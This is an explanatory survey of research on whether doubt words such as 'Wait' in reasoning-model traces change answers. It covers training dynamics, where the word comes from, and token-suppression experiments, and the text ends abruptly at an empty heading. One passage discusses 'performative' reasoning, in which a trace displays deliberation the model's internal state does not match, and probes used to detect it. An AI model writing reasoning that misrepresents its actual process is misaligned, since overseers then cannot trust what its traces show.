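# Whether expressions of doubt in AI reasoning are functional or performative

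## What doubt words are, and what it would mean for them to work

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Traces from many of these models are full of phrases like "Wait", "Hmm", "maybe" and "let me double-check", which in a person's speech would signal uncertainty or a decision to go back over something. What the phrases do in a model is a matter of dispute. Given the problem 17 × 24, a model might write something like this (an invented example):

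> 24 is 20 + 4. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408. Wait, is that right? Let me do it the other way. 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, and 240 + 168 = 408. Yes. The answer is 408.

The total was 408 both before and after "Wait". The text alone doesn't show whether the second calculation would have caught a mistake. The model may have been going to answer 408 whatever the result, in which case the question had no effect on the answer.

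"Wait" in this trace is a doubt word, which is a word or phrase that signals uncertainty or an upcoming re-check. Re-checking means reviewing, verifying or revising earlier working, and it can happen with or without a doubt word before it.

Real traces follow the same pattern at greater length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) prints one from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. Near the start the model wrote "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". It then worked out that 2 + 1 = 3, went back over the phrase "half that much" three times (opening with "Wait", "hold on" and "Alternatively") and answered 3. Re-checks can also lead away from a right answer. On a harder problem, about seating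 eight people at a round table, the model reached the correct 720 early on, got 240 by another route, and had arrived at 480 by its twentieth round of reconsidering.

### Tokens, probabilities and training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

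$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that after "the total is 408." the model gives "So" a probability of 0.5, "Wait" 0.3 and "The" 0.2. Researchers usually block a word by setting its logit to a large negative number, which is called suppression. Suppressing "Wait" makes its probability practically zero and raises the other two to about 0.71 and 0.29. The distribution's entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, is a rough measure of uncertainty. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

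A single word can matter because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for every later token. If "Wait" was usually followed by a second look in the model's training text, then writing "Wait" makes a second look more likely. It is equally possible that the model would have taken the second look anyway, and that "Wait" merely came first.

Much of the dispute is about how models learned to express doubt. One route is outcome-based reinforcement learning (outcome-based RL), which rewards a model only for the correctness of its final answer. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker marks each answer, and training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version that also rewards correct formatting, weighted equally with accuracy. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each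 attempt's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 are correctly formatted and four have the right answer, each of those four scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.

That score covers the whole attempt, including idle remarks. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for the journal *Nature*, objected to reading the traces as a record of the model's process, because tangents and dead ends in a successful attempt earn the same credit as the steps that solved the problem. Training therefore also reinforces a "Wait" that accomplished nothing, as long as the answer is right. "Wait" may still be useful, but the reward isn't evidence that it is.

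Zero-RL is outcome-based RL applied directly to a base model, with no earlier fine-tuning on reasoning traces. A distilled model instead learns by imitation, through fine-tuning on traces that another model, its teacher, wrote. DeepSeek-AI made six distilled models using 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces. A distilled model can pick up "Wait" from its teacher as it would any other phrase.

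### The "aha moment"

Doubt words became famous through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the zero-RL forerunner of R1. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An intermediate version was working on the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ and had reached a fourth-degree equation by repeated squaring. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek-AI presented this as a model learning to rethink without anyone teaching it to, and wrote of "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning".

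Three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and these words became five to seven times as frequent over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400.

The report shows little more than that the words and the accuracy rose together. The printed excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so a reader cannot see whether starting over helped, and the new attempt begins with the same squaring step as before. The surge in "wait" may also be partly due to a change in training, given its timing. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both response length and performance jumped.

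DeepSeek-AI trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Marjanović and colleagues warn that the model's human-like patterns may come largely from such curated examples. R1 solves 97.3% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, so its remark about not being "super confident" when given 2 + 1 is easier to read as borrowed phrasing than as a report on its own state, though the remark alone can't show which.

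d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turned the anecdote into something testable. On their definition, a saved version of a model has an "aha moment" on a problem if every earlier version almost always failed the problem, earlier versions rarely changed strategy partway through a trace, and traces in which the current version does change strategy are right more often than its traces overall. They went through more than a million traces in mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Changes of strategy appeared in about 6.3% of traces and typically went with lower accuracy, and cases that met the full definition were "vanishingly rare". Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and at most 1,000 steps of training, against 671 billion and 10,400 for R1-Zero, so the result doesn't refute what DeepSeek-AI saw. It does count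 against treating a mid-trace "Wait" as a sign of insight by default.

### The word, the re-check and the information

The "aha" story runs together three questions that can have different answers.

A doubt word is functional if removing or altering it would change the model's conclusion, or its accuracy over many problems. Likewise, a re-check is functional only if the conclusion or the accuracy would be different without it. These are separate questions because a doubt word and a re-check can each occur without the other. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that a model can reflect without writing "wait". A model can also write "wait" without reflecting, as in a line they quote from a trained model, "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

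The remaining question is whether the word is informative, meaning that low confidence or an error is more likely when it appears, whether or not it causes anything. Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces, of which 400 contain "Wait". The final answer is wrong in 80 of those 400 traces and in 60 of the other 600. The error rate is 20% with the word and 10% without it, so the word is informative, even though 80% of the traces that contain it are right. If a researcher then blocks "Wait" and the model gets the same 140 problems wrong, the word was a sign of difficulty but did not affect which answers were wrong.

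| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | "Wait" appears mostly where confidence is low, and blocking it costs accuracy | A researcher inserts "Wait" at a fixed point in every trace, and some answers change as a result |
| **Inert** | "Wait" appears mostly on problems the model gets wrong, and blocking it changes nothing | "Wait" appears at the same rate everywhere, out of habit, and blocking it changes nothing |

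Most readers of a trace probably assume the top left cell. The experiments by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro illustrate the two mixed cells. Their models' unprompted changes of strategy seem to belong in the bottom left, since they were associated with wrong answers and the paper calls them symptoms of unstable inference. In another experiment, the researchers let a model finish, then gave it the problem again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". They added the line to every problem, so its presence carried no information about the model's state. Yet reconsideration raised accuracy where entropy on the first attempt had been high, with a reported gain of 8.41 percentage points on MATH-500. That result belongs in the top right, but the model also got a second attempt and an instruction to think step by step, so the gain can't be attributed to the word "Wait" alone.

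Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use "performative" for text that reads as open deliberation when the model has already settled on an answer internally. The term describes a mismatch between the text and the model's state, so performative text can still have effects and isn't necessarily inert. A performative "Wait" could still occasionally trigger a re-check that leads the model to abandon a correct answer.

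### Where researchers disagree

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* that doubt words are critical to performance, because blocking them reduced performance significantly while blocking random tokens had little effect.

Others think most re-checking is redundant. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked a similar set of words and got shorter traces with little loss of accuracy. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that over 90% of re-checks leave the answer unchanged.

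A more recent view is that the answer depends on the task, the model and the place in the trace. Boppana and colleagues find performative reasoning mainly on easy questions, and Kou and colleagues find that the same word is stronger evidence at some stages of one model's training than at others.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers did not all manipulate the same thing. Qian and colleagues single out tokens that include "So" and "Therefore", which express no doubt. Wang and colleagues block a list of words that includes "but", "now" and "any". Kang and colleagues count as reflection whatever a model writes between one candidate answer and the next, so their finding is about re-checks rather than particular words. Most re-checks could be redundant even if a few connecting words are hard to do without.

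### What each kind of test can show

Blocking a word tests whether the model needs it. If accuracy falls, either the blocked tokens supplied something the model needed, or blocking them lowered accuracy by forcing the model into text unlike anything it would normally write. Qian and colleagues partly check for the second possibility by blocking an equal number of random tokens. If accuracy holds, the model can do without the word, but it may well still re-check its work. In the 17 × 24 trace, the model could have gone straight to "Let me do it the other way", and Wang and colleagues found that models kept verifying their results with the words blocked.

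Inserting a doubt word tests whether it is enough to trigger a re-check that improves the answer. The best-known example is budget forcing, in which researchers control how long a model reasons, either by cutting it off or by adding "Wait" when it tries to stop. But adding "Wait" also makes the model write more, and the extra text might help whatever word it begins with. A fair test would compare "Wait" with a neutral word inserted at the same points.

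Researchers cut off or alter the trace to find out whether an answer depends on a given part of it. In the example, they could stop the trace after "the total is 408" and demand an answer. If the model gives 408, everything from "Wait" onwards made no difference to the conclusion. A wrong early answer is harder to interpret, because an abrupt demand is an odd prompt and the model might have held the right answer without producing it. Researchers could also alter a single step, such as by changing 340 to 350, and let the model continue. If it concludes 418, the answer depends on the altered step. If it concludes 408, either the model never relied on that step or the re-check repaired it, and the researcher has to read the rest of the trace to find out which.

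To measure a model's internal state when it writes "Wait", which these interventions don't do, researchers use a probe. This is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the coming answer, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a partial trace, which of four options a model would finally choose. They compared the probes' accuracy with that of a second language model given only the text, and used the gap as an informal measure of how performative the reasoning was. If the probe assigns 95% probability to one option while all four are still under consideration in the text, the expressed doubt does not match the internal confidence. But the model may not use the information that a probe can decode. The probe's confidence may also drop just as "Wait" appears without the word having caused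 the drop, and testing whether it did requires an intervention on the word.

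## How models come to write "Wait"

Where a model's training history is public, it mostly suggests that the model learned to write "Wait" by imitating text that included reasoning traces, and that reinforcement learning then changed how often the model used it. In principle, outcome-based reinforcement learning could also explain a "Wait" that accomplishes nothing, because it credits every word in a successful attempt and so can make the word a habit.

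### How a reward for answers reaches single words

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the company's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The advantage score described earlier comes from this algorithm. For attempt $i$ of $G$, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

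Every token in the attempt becomes more likely where it occurred if the advantage is positive, and less likely if the advantage is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem. The four right ones earn a reward of 1, and the four wrong ones earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. "Wait" appears in three of the right solutions and one of the wrong ones.

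| | Solutions | Advantage of each | Solutions with "Wait" | Sum of advantages on "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 4 | +1 | 3 | +3 |
| **Wrong** | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **All** | 8 | | 4 | +2 |

If the model was equally likely to write "Wait" in all eight solutions, this update makes the word more likely, even if none of the three uses in the right solutions helped. A success on a harder problem gets more weight. If only one solution in eight is right, it gets a weight of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38, so one "Wait" in the right solution offsets seven in the wrong ones.

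Some of this is luck, which tends to even out. Suppose "Wait" has no effect on correctness. In groups like the one above, a split of three to one or better in favour of the right solutions would still come up about 24% of the time, and the opposite split would be equally common. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that giving every token the same advantage can make the updates noisier, but on average this noise makes "Wait" neither more nor less likely. Appearing in good solutions isn't enough either, because training also reinforces whatever the model wrote at the points in those solutions where it could have written "Wait" and didn't. On average the two effects cancel. The frequency of a word that doesn't affect correctness should therefore drift up and down. For it to rise steadily, the word has to improve the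 odds of a right answer in at least some places, or the training procedure has to favour it for some other reason.

Kou and colleagues argue that when "Wait" sometimes leads to a re-check that catches an error, training makes the model more likely to re-check after writing "Wait", but not more likely to write "Wait" in response to an error. The model may then write it where nothing is wrong. The training procedure can also encourage doubt words by favouring long wrong answers, which have more room for them. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified a bias in GRPO, which divides each response's contribution to the training objective by its length. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token solution is therefore penalised half as much as a token of a wrong 500-token solution, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. When they removed this division and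 the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers became substantially shorter and test performance was maintained.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only what a model already writes occasionally. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several attempts but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. DeepSeek's researchers took this to mean that training had made existing right answers more frequent without adding fundamental ability. By the same logic, training cannot reinforce "Wait" in a model that never writes it.

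### Large gains without the word

Kou and colleagues tested this by counting "wait" in 120 models' sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems. Their main comparison covers 18 zero-RL runs that started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 families. All nine used "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, which the researchers count as lacking the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below that threshold. The count is 22 of 23 if it includes released models that the researchers left out because they could not roughly reproduce their published accuracy.

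The accuracy gains are hard to interpret because a base model's score depends heavily on how the researcher formats the question. Liu and colleagues got 0% on MATH-500 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the prompt template that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, and 69% from the same model with no template. Part of a zero-RL gain can therefore come from recovering from an unsuitable prompt. The largest gain in Kou and colleagues' examples is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's, from 10.8% to 91.4%, but they acknowledge that its template lowers the starting score. The final scores don't have this problem, and they are more informative when the models share a base. All four models below come from Qwen2.5-32B.

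| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Zero-RL | 83.8% | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 89.6% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. At QwQ-32B's rate, it would have written it more than 10,000 times. A model can clearly score around 90% on MATH-500 while almost never writing "wait". But three of the four models score around 90%, so the benchmark is too easy to show whether the models that write "Wait" would do better on harder problems.

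In their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, Kou and colleagues found practically no sentences opening with "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check", which might have taken the place of "wait". The only common opener from their list of revision words was "however", which can introduce a correction but also has many other uses. These models may well have re-checked their work in plainer language, which a count of doubt words would miss.

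The exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning the rate was 0.29 per 1,000, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The model kept writing the word when the researchers changed the sampling settings, so the result is probably not a measurement artifact. The same recipe gave a rate of 0.04 on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, and a different recipe gave 0.03 on the 4B base. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the smaller model, because Qwen's developers had raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining. It is not publicly known whether that data contained reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can make the word more frequent even when the base model almost never writes it, although 0.29 is less than a tenth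 of the rate in the distilled model above.

### Where the word comes from

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has a much more reliable effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from a base that didn't use "Wait", 13 adopted it, at a median of 3.54 uses per 1,000 tokens. Some of them, including QwQ-32B, also had reinforcement learning afterwards, but fine-tuning alone is enough. Microsoft's Phi-4 never wrote the word in the sample, while its fine-tuned version, Phi-4-reasoning, writes it 1.56 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

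The most detailed history is of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released saved versions from every stage of training. After pretraining on general text, the model used "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data that in this case included thinking traces. It was 4.94 by the end of the base model's training, which came before any reinforcement learning.

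This evidence shows at which stage of training the model picked up the word, but not which documents it came from. Mid-training also changed other things, including accuracy on MATH-500, which rose from 0.1% to 35.7%. In a blind check, human annotators judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, so the model often used the word without re-checking anything. The comparisons between models are also observational, since their developers used different data and methods. Still, it is hard to see what other than the traces would put the same word into so many unrelated models.

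Base models that don't use "wait" may also be getting rarer. Kou and colleagues found nearly five uses of the word per 1,000 tokens in the base model of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, and about one to two in each of the four base models they tested from Qwen's newer 3.5 series. A model trained with reinforcement learning directly from such a base may therefore not have invented its own expressions of doubt.

### Re-checking before reinforcement learning

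R1-Zero is the best-known case of doubt words becoming more frequent under zero-RL, but those words also had an earlier source in its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues ran the base model on 500 competition problems and found that it already re-checked its work on a fair number of them. In one response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

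They found re-checking in nearly all of the base models they examined, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families. To detect it, they searched for phrases such as "double-check", "re-evaluate" and "think again", then used a second language model to confirm that the response reflected on its work. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives, so their counts show little about how often base models write "Wait", but they are evidence that re-checking comes before reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports a similar result for a small Qwen2.5 model, which occasionally re-checked its answers before any training on traces, though much less often than its distilled counterpart. Kou and colleagues also cite work by the company Essential AI that traces self-correction to pretraining.

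R1-Zero re-checked more often than its base model, but its responses were also roughly eight times as long, based on Liu and colleagues' averages for both right and wrong answers. According to Kou and colleagues, DeepSeek-AI did not adjust its counts of reflective words for length, so longer responses alone could account for a five- to sevenfold rise in those words. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different problems. Longer responses also can't explain the change in "wait" itself, which went from nearly absent to common. That looks more like reinforcement learning multiplying a rare word that the base model already had.

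Other training runs show a gradual increase. *Logic-RL* (2025) tracked individual words through 1,800 steps and found that "check" and "verify" rose slowly. The model was already verifying its work by step 10 and never produced the "Wait, wait" of DeepSeek's example. *SRPO* (2025) describes little checking at the start and clear reflection and backtracking later, and concludes that the model developed self-verification during training. But it counted responses that contain certain reflection patterns and didn't comparably measure what the base model could do when sampled many times, so the count can't distinguish a new behaviour from a rare one that became common.

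A base model seems to learn more from reinforcement learning if it already re-checks its work. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Before this training, Qwen-2.5-3B often verified its results and backed out of failing approaches, while Llama-3.2-3B rarely did. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

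The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained these behaviours, after which reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help, so extra text alone can't explain the improvement. In this setting, re-checking made a real difference to what the model could learn, and the model picked it up from the data. Putting the checks into words was less important. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on its attempts.

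### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited "Wait"

Once a model already uses "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it does so depends on the training recipe. OLMo-3's developers released a zero-RL version of the model, OLMo-3 RL-Zero, with checkpoints from its training run. Kou and colleagues found that the model used "wait" 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens at the start of the run, 17.0 times at step 1,900 and 12.4 times at the end. Over the same run, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 52% to 85%.

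The word's form also changed during training. At the start, 89% of uses had the standard form "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma. By the end only 37.5% did, as the model increasingly wrote phrases like "Wait no" and "Wait let me". Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of all uses, and sentences beginning with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that the model solved at the beginning, middle and end of training, "wait" appeared 10, 16 and then 36 times in solutions of broadly similar length.

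"Wait" became more frequent and more careless in form, which looks like a habit forming, and some of the new uses only restate values that were already correct. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection to errors. But it kept that connection in a test where they planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's working, so it was not purely decorative.

Other training recipes had different effects. When the researchers ran their own version of GRPO for 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base, the rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the released run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. In OLMo-3 Think, which went through supervised fine-tuning on traces before reinforcement learning, the rate barely changed (from 3.9 to 4.5), and the comma came back. So rewarding right answers doesn't necessarily make a model write "Wait" more often,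 and it isn't known which part of the released recipe caused the increase.

Kou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't normally write "wait", to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would increase its use, but after 400 steps of their GRPO recipe, the word never appeared in about 3 million tokens. Accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

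"Wait" might instead have disappeared because training favoured shorter responses, since almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among responses that finished, the rate of "Wait" again fell from 7.45 to under 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. They conclude that training penalised the word itself. That is probably right, but the control is incomplete because 23% of the fine-tuned model's responses still did not finish, and some were stuck in loops that would have hit any limit. If "Wait" was especially common in those unfinished responses, training would have made it rarer for that reason.

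In a parallel experiment, the researchers replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the same solutions. If the text works equally well after either word, the planted "Wait" probably didn't introduce a real re-check. Reinforcement learning also reduced the use of "Next," to 12% of its earlier rate. The result is therefore good evidence that outcome-based RL can remove a superficial habit within a few hundred steps, but weaker evidence about a "Wait" that a model learned together with the re-check that follows it.

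### What the word's origin implies about its function

The habit explanation is wrong about the order of events for most of these models, since reinforcement learning rarely introduced "Wait" and sometimes removed it. But a word learned by imitation can still affect a model's reasoning. If "Wait" usually opened a re-check in the traces a model learned from, the model may have come to depend on the word to start one, even though a different model re-checks without it. QwQ-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B score about the same on MATH-500, yet blocking "Wait" could lower QwQ's accuracy and would leave Open-Reasoner-Zero's practically unchanged.

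The results also come from a limited range of models. Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning runs on open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems in English. Most of the released training histories are single runs. R1-Zero is about twenty times larger than the largest of these models. Kou and colleagues mention a 2026 report of self-verification emerging under zero-RL in a model with a trillion parameters, but that report doesn't give the base model's own rate of "wait", so we can't tell whether the model started using the word during reinforcement learning or already used it before.

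## What happens when the words are blocked

QwQ-32B learned "Wait" from reasoning traces and uses it often, yet it scores about as well on competition mathematics when researchers block that word and 16 others. Some smaller models lose more than 12 percentage points with the same words blocked, and in a separate experiment, blocking a different set of words seriously hurt performance. The results differ partly because researchers blocked different words and set different limits on how much the models could write.

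### How suppression works

Wang and colleagues call their method NoWait. To choose which words to block, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on the 2025 AIME and picked out frequent words from its traces. Of the 17 they settled on, nine can signal hesitation or a change of course ("wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah", "maybe", "but", "however", "alternative" and "alternatively"), and three refer to checking ("check", "double-check" and "verify"). The other five are the everyday words "now", "again", "any", "other" and "another".

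Wang and colleagues then searched each model's vocabulary for every token that contained a listed word. A vocabulary can hold separate tokens for "wait", "Wait" and "WAIT", so blocking one leaves the others available. They removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". Without this filtering, they would also have blocked words like "know", which contains "now", "many", which contains "any", and "distribution", which contains "but".

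When a word takes up several tokens, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, block it at its last token. If "Alternatively" consists of tokens 201, 305 and 412, the software blocks 412 whenever the model has just written 201 and 305. The model can still begin the word but has to continue differently.

Let $B$ be the set of tokens blocked at a given step. Setting their logits to $-\infty$ removes them from the sum over the vocabulary, so every other token then has the probability

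$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - \sum_{b \in B} p(b)}$$

Blocking a word raises the probabilities of all the remaining words by the same factor, so the model chooses among them in the same proportions as before. Suppose that after "the total is 408." a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6, "So" 0.3 and "But" 0.1. Suppose also that it re-checks its work 80% of the time after "Wait" or "But", and 20% of the time after "So" (as in "So let me verify that").

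| | Nothing blocked | "Wait" blocked | "Wait" and "But" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of "Wait"** | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of "So"** | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Probability of "But"** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Chance of a re-check here** | 62% | 35% | 20% |
| **Chance of at least one re-check in four such places** | 98% | 82% | 59% |

Blocking "Wait" nearly halves the number of re-checks in this invented case. But if a single re-check is enough to catch a mistake, the model still catches most of the mistakes it caught before, and its accuracy might barely change.

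### Seventeen words in larger models

Wang and colleagues tested three text models that they describe as trained by reinforcement learning. They report five runs per benchmark with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and counted any trace that reached the limit as wrong. AMC 2023 has 40 questions from an easier competition than the AIME, which has 30 problems a year.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, normal → blocked | Average tokens, normal → blocked |
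|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.25% → 95.50% | 7,542 → 5,267 |
| | AIME 2024 | 73.33% → 71.33% | 14,142 → 11,907 |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.67% → 68.00% | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.00% → 96.00% | 6,366 → 4,524 |
| | AIME 2024 | 70.00% → 69.33% | 15,161 → 11,185 |
| | AIME 2025 | 59.33% → 62.67% | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.50% → 96.67% | 6,424 → 5,560 |
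| | AIME 2024 | 81.33% → 83.33% | 12,720 → 10,732 |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.67% → 64.44% | 14,987 → 12,930 |

Blocking the words shortened traces by 13% to 31%. Accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in four, mostly by amounts too small to interpret. QwQ's 2-point drop on AIME 2024, for example, was a fall from 110 right answers to 107 out of 150 (five runs of 30 problems). If the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a loss of 10 points. The totals can also hide changes in individual answers, since blocking could have made ten right answers wrong and seven wrong answers right.

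The same models do much worse when they skip the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also told the models in the prompt that they had already finished thinking, and set a limit of 10,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.67% for QwQ and 25.33% for Qwen3-32B. These models need to write out their reasoning, but on this evidence they don't need the 17 words to do it well.

Models go on checking their work when the words are blocked. On an AMC problem with two equations in $x$ and $y$, Qwen3-32B normally reached the answer, 36, and then kept redoing essentially the same algebra, with remarks like "let me just think again". With the words blocked, it discarded an impossible root, substituted its solution into both equations and stopped.

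A second published example is less reassuring. QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons about images and video, was asked what happens to a pendulum's energy when an experimenter adds something to the apparatus. In the normal trace of 2,119 tokens, the model argues from conservation of energy that nothing changes. In the blocked trace of 445 tokens, it gives the same answer but only describes the video and never works out what happens to the energy. Wang and colleagues call this trace more straightforward, but the model could equally have been going to choose that option anyway.

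In the same trace, the model wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" for "other" in the middle of English sentences. All three English words are on the list, and none of them expresses doubt in these sentences. The model got around the block on these ordinary words by switching languages.

### Where the same words cost accuracy

Blocking lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons on image benchmarks. Most losses were under 3 points, but Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a vision model that Wang and colleagues also class as trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 34.75% to 27.50% on EMMA-mini, a test that requires combining text and images. Its traces on that test became 60% shorter, the largest reduction on any image benchmark.

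Distilled models had the largest losses when the 17 words were blocked. The table gives the changes in percentage points. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (RL-trained) | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (distilled) | −0.8 | −5.3 | −16.7 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (distilled) | −3.0 | −4.7 | −14.6 | −5.4 |
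| Qwen3-4B (distilled) | +1.8 | −4.7 | −13.3 | +22.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) | −1.0 | −8.0 | −8.7 | −8.2 |

The 22.7-point gain is probably an error, because it would put a 4-billion-parameter model well above the unblocked 32-billion one. The AIME 2025 losses in the distilled Qwen3 models are harder to dismiss. All three models scored lower, by 2.4 to 3.2 standard errors on the same rough calculation used for QwQ.

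Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the words because they learned the structure of reasoning by imitation, and that blocking the words disrupts it. This is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B scored only 66.67% with nothing blocked, below the 14B model's 78.00%, the 8B's 74.61% and the 4B's 70.00%. With the words blocked, the four models scored 64.44%, 61.33%, 60.00% and 56.67%, from largest to smallest. Much of the contrast between Qwen3-32B and the smaller models therefore comes from its surprisingly low starting score. On GPQA-Diamond, where the unblocked scores are in the expected order, Qwen3-32B lost slightly more than the 14B and 8B models did.

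The training labels are also less distinct than they look. Wang and colleagues call Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B distilled, but Kou and colleagues class them as fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning, the same route as QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

### Small models with little room to write

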